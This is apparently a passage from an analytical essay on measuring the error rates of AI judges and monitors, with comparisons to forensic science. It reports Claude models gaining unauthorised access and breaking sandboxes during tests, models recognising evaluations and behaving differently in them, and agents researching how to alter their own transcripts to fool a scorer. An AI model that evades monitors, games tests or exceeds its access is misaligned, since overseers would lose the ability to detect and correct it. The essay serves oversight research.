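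A judge may also be more lenient towards models from its own family, which is a particular concern when a company builds its monitors from the models they watch. Suppose two companies' models each misbehave in 4% of tasks, and the judge is from the same family as one of them. It clears 99% of logs without misconduct from either model, but catches 90% of the unrelated model's misconduct and only 60% of the related model's. It will then flag 4.6% of the unrelated model's logs and 3.4% of the related model's. Correcting both figures with the average sensitivity of 75% gives 4.8% and 3.2%, so the related model appears to misbehave a third less often, although the true rates are equal. Correcting each figure with the judge's sensitivity for that model gives 4% for both.

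*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) addresses this kind of error. Under its checklist, researchers should justify using one set of labels for several judged models and report how much the judge's quality differs between them. Quality is measured as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction. In the example it is 0.89 for one model and 0.59 for the other, so researchers should not correct both with the same figures. The paper also found that when two models are nearly tied, a small bias left after correction can put the wrong one ahead. Researchers should therefore be most suspicious of an AI judge's results when ranking similar models, which is a common use.

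### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic used an AI judge on a very large scale in August 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A first search by AI agents covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and led to the disclosure of three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them only while collecting material for METR.

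The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The result is even weaker evidence if the designers had those incidents in mind when they built the search. Anthropic could estimate sensitivity far better by adding several hundred transcripts with known misconduct of different kinds, some of it subtle.

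A judge's error rates also don't cover everything that can go wrong. The first search missed the fourth incident because the transcript was not among those searched, so even a perfect judge would have missed it. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to test coverage and detection as separate claims inside AI companies. The first claim is that monitors cover all internal uses of AI, and the second is that they would detect a rogue agent where they do operate. A third claim is that the monitors themselves can be trusted, which is hard to take for granted when Claude reviews Claude. The models in the Montreal experiment made correlated errors, which suggests that a judge from another company would help, but perhaps not very much.

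When misconduct is rare, an AI judge also needs extremely high specificity. If Claude cleared 99.99% of the innocent transcripts among the 9.2 million, it would still flag about 920 of them. With only a handful of real incidents, almost every flag would be false, so a flag can only justify having a person review the transcript.

### Models that judge whether they are in a test

AI models also judge whether their own situation is authentic. A test scenario is a kind of fake, with invented companies, colleagues and files. A model can miss the fake by mistaking a test for real work, or raise a false alarm by mistaking real work for a test.

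In *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. These scores don't show how often a model mistakes real work for a test, because that depends on the threshold the model sets when acting on its own suspicions. The models tested are now old, and researchers have since built another benchmark, *EvalDetectBench* (2026).

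Newer models often suspect that they are being tested. In tests by AISI, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This is a serious concern for people who design such tests, but it does not measure how well Mythos 5.2 recognises them, because a model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100%. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the share of real tasks in which the model has the same suspicion. If that share were 48%, the suspicion would be only twice as likely in a test as in real use. A case also counted towards the 96% if the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not it concluded that it was.

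### What test results can predict

Test results are a poor guide to a model's behaviour in use if the model behaves differently when it classifies a task as a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 96% of tests, the testers will see misbehaviour in about 0.5% of them. If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, it will misbehave in about 9.5% of real tasks, 19 times the measured rate. The correction for judge error doesn't help, because even a perfect judge would find misbehaviour in only about 0.5% of the tests.

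These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The difficulty has come up in a dispute about an incident in AISI's own tests. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

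Either explanation could account for Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

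To decide between the explanations, one could look only at runs in which the model showed no suspicion. But if 96% of runs arouse suspicion, only about 40 in 1,000 are left. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40, its true rate of misconduct in such runs could be as high as about 7%. Those 40 may also be unusual, for instance because their tasks were easier. The method also relies on the model writing its suspicion down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Silence is therefore becoming weaker evidence that the model suspects nothing.

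Suspicion could also make a model's test results worse than its real behavior would be. A model that believes a network is fake may attack it more freely than it would attack a real one, as a person might in a game.

### When a model takes a real situation for a test

A model's belief that it is in a simulation is dangerous when it is wrong. In the four incidents that Anthropic described in September, the people running the test told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. If a model accepts such a statement, the real companies it finds look like part of the exercise. That mistake would reveal little about the model's judgement, because the testers supplied the false information, but it would do the same harm as one caused by poor judgement.

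When the base rate of tests is low, a model will often be wrong when it calls a task fake. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's tasks is a test, and the model recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. Only 1.6% of the tasks it labels as tests would be tests. A model that learned about its surroundings mainly from test scenarios may expect tests to be much more common than they are in everyday use.

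Treating real work as a test can harm people who never agreed to take part, while treating a test as real does almost no harm. Under a rule that weighs the harm from each kind of error, a model should therefore act as if its situation is real unless it is practically certain that it isn't, in which case its verdict would hardly matter.

The error rate should be easy to estimate, at least for suspicions that the model writes down. A company usually knows which tasks were tests, and it has many real ones. It could count how often the model's reasoning in real tasks mentions a suspected test, and publish that figure beside the one for tests. The company's record of which tasks were tests can also be wrong, as in the four cybersecurity incidents, where the testers mistakenly believed the exercises were offline.

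### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic relies on tests and monitors of this kind when it tells the public how dangerous its models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes it one of its main claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The claim rests partly on the company's alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, in which an AI judge evaluates evidence about its own model family.

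In October, METR published an outside opinion, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

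The doubt about detecting a higher risk is the most serious of these criticisms. A clean result is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model would be less likely to produce one. If a safe model passes an assessment 98% of the time, and a misaligned model that recognises most of the tests passes 80% of the time, a pass would lower a 10% prior probability of misalignment only to about 8%.

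Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could also veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and METR's conclusions did not change. METR therefore had much less access than PCAST wanted independent testers to have in forensic science, but it had enough to show that the public evidence had given too favourable an impression.

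Researchers are also trying to read a model's internal activity directly, which could reveal a suspicion or a plan that the model never writes down. Lindsey, writing in December for Anthropic's interpretability team, says that the company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These tools need validation as much as any other verifier. If one outputs "this is a test", testers have to establish how often it does so when the model has no such suspicion, and it is hard to know independently what a model suspects.

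### How far the forensic comparison holds

The base-rate problem in polygraph screening for spies also applies to detecting AI misconduct. However, the false-positive rate is easier to test when the judge is software. To show with 95% confidence that a judge clears at least 99.99% of innocent logs, testers need about 30,000 innocent logs without a false flag. An AI judge can process that many, which a fingerprint examiner could not. People need to investigate only the flagged logs, because a log that the judge doesn't flag can't be a false alarm. They can't measure sensitivity this way, because the missed cases are among the unflagged logs.

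The comparison is much weaker where the judged system adapts, because a model can change its behaviour in response to a judge, whereas a fingerprint doesn't change when examiners improve. If a developer trains a model using the judge's verdicts, the model may learn to satisfy the judge without behaving any better. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is already hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Agents can also adapt during a task, even to a judge they only expect. METR found that the agents in the July incident did extensive research on altering their own transcripts because they expected an automatic scorer to read them, although OpenAI had apparently not set one up.

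A judge's sensitivity can therefore fall even if the judge doesn't change. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that the agents in recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in their reasoning and logs, and that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers. A sensitivity measured on such careless agents will be too high for more careful ones. In this respect AI judges are more like deepfake detectors, whose missed-fake rates go out of date with each new generator, than like fingerprint examiners. Companies should repeat the test whenever the judge or the model it monitors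 changes.

The other large difference is ground truth. A firearms researcher can fire a known gun and keep the cartridge case. A tester can tell a model to misbehave and keep the log, but misconduct on request may look different from misconduct that a model arrives at by itself, which is the kind that matters. Tests of models are also harder to disguise. Analysts in Houston recognised about 6% of the blind tests in their casework, compared with 96% for Mythos 5.2, and the gap is large even though the second figure counts suspicions. Some kinds of misconduct also depend on why a model acted, for instance whether it knew that a system was real. Lindsey observes that investigations often hinge on what a model was "thinking", which a tester cannot establish the way a researcher can establish which gun fired a cartridge case.

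Authenticity is easier to test than intent. Researchers could take several thousand genuine logs, have both people and AI agents alter half of them, keep the originals out of reach and measure how often an AI judge is wrong about each half. This would provide a first estimate of both error rates, but it wouldn't show how well the judge performs against an agent that has studied it. In real investigations, a second record that the agent can't change serves the same purpose as the originals. Rein argues that developers should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted input and protect the systems that record them as carefully as any other critical security system.

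METR's investigators received transcripts with no times for individual actions, so they reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 that OpenAI could retrieve. Even if all 20 matched, the error rate for the other times could have been as high as about 14% (the 95% upper confidence limit).
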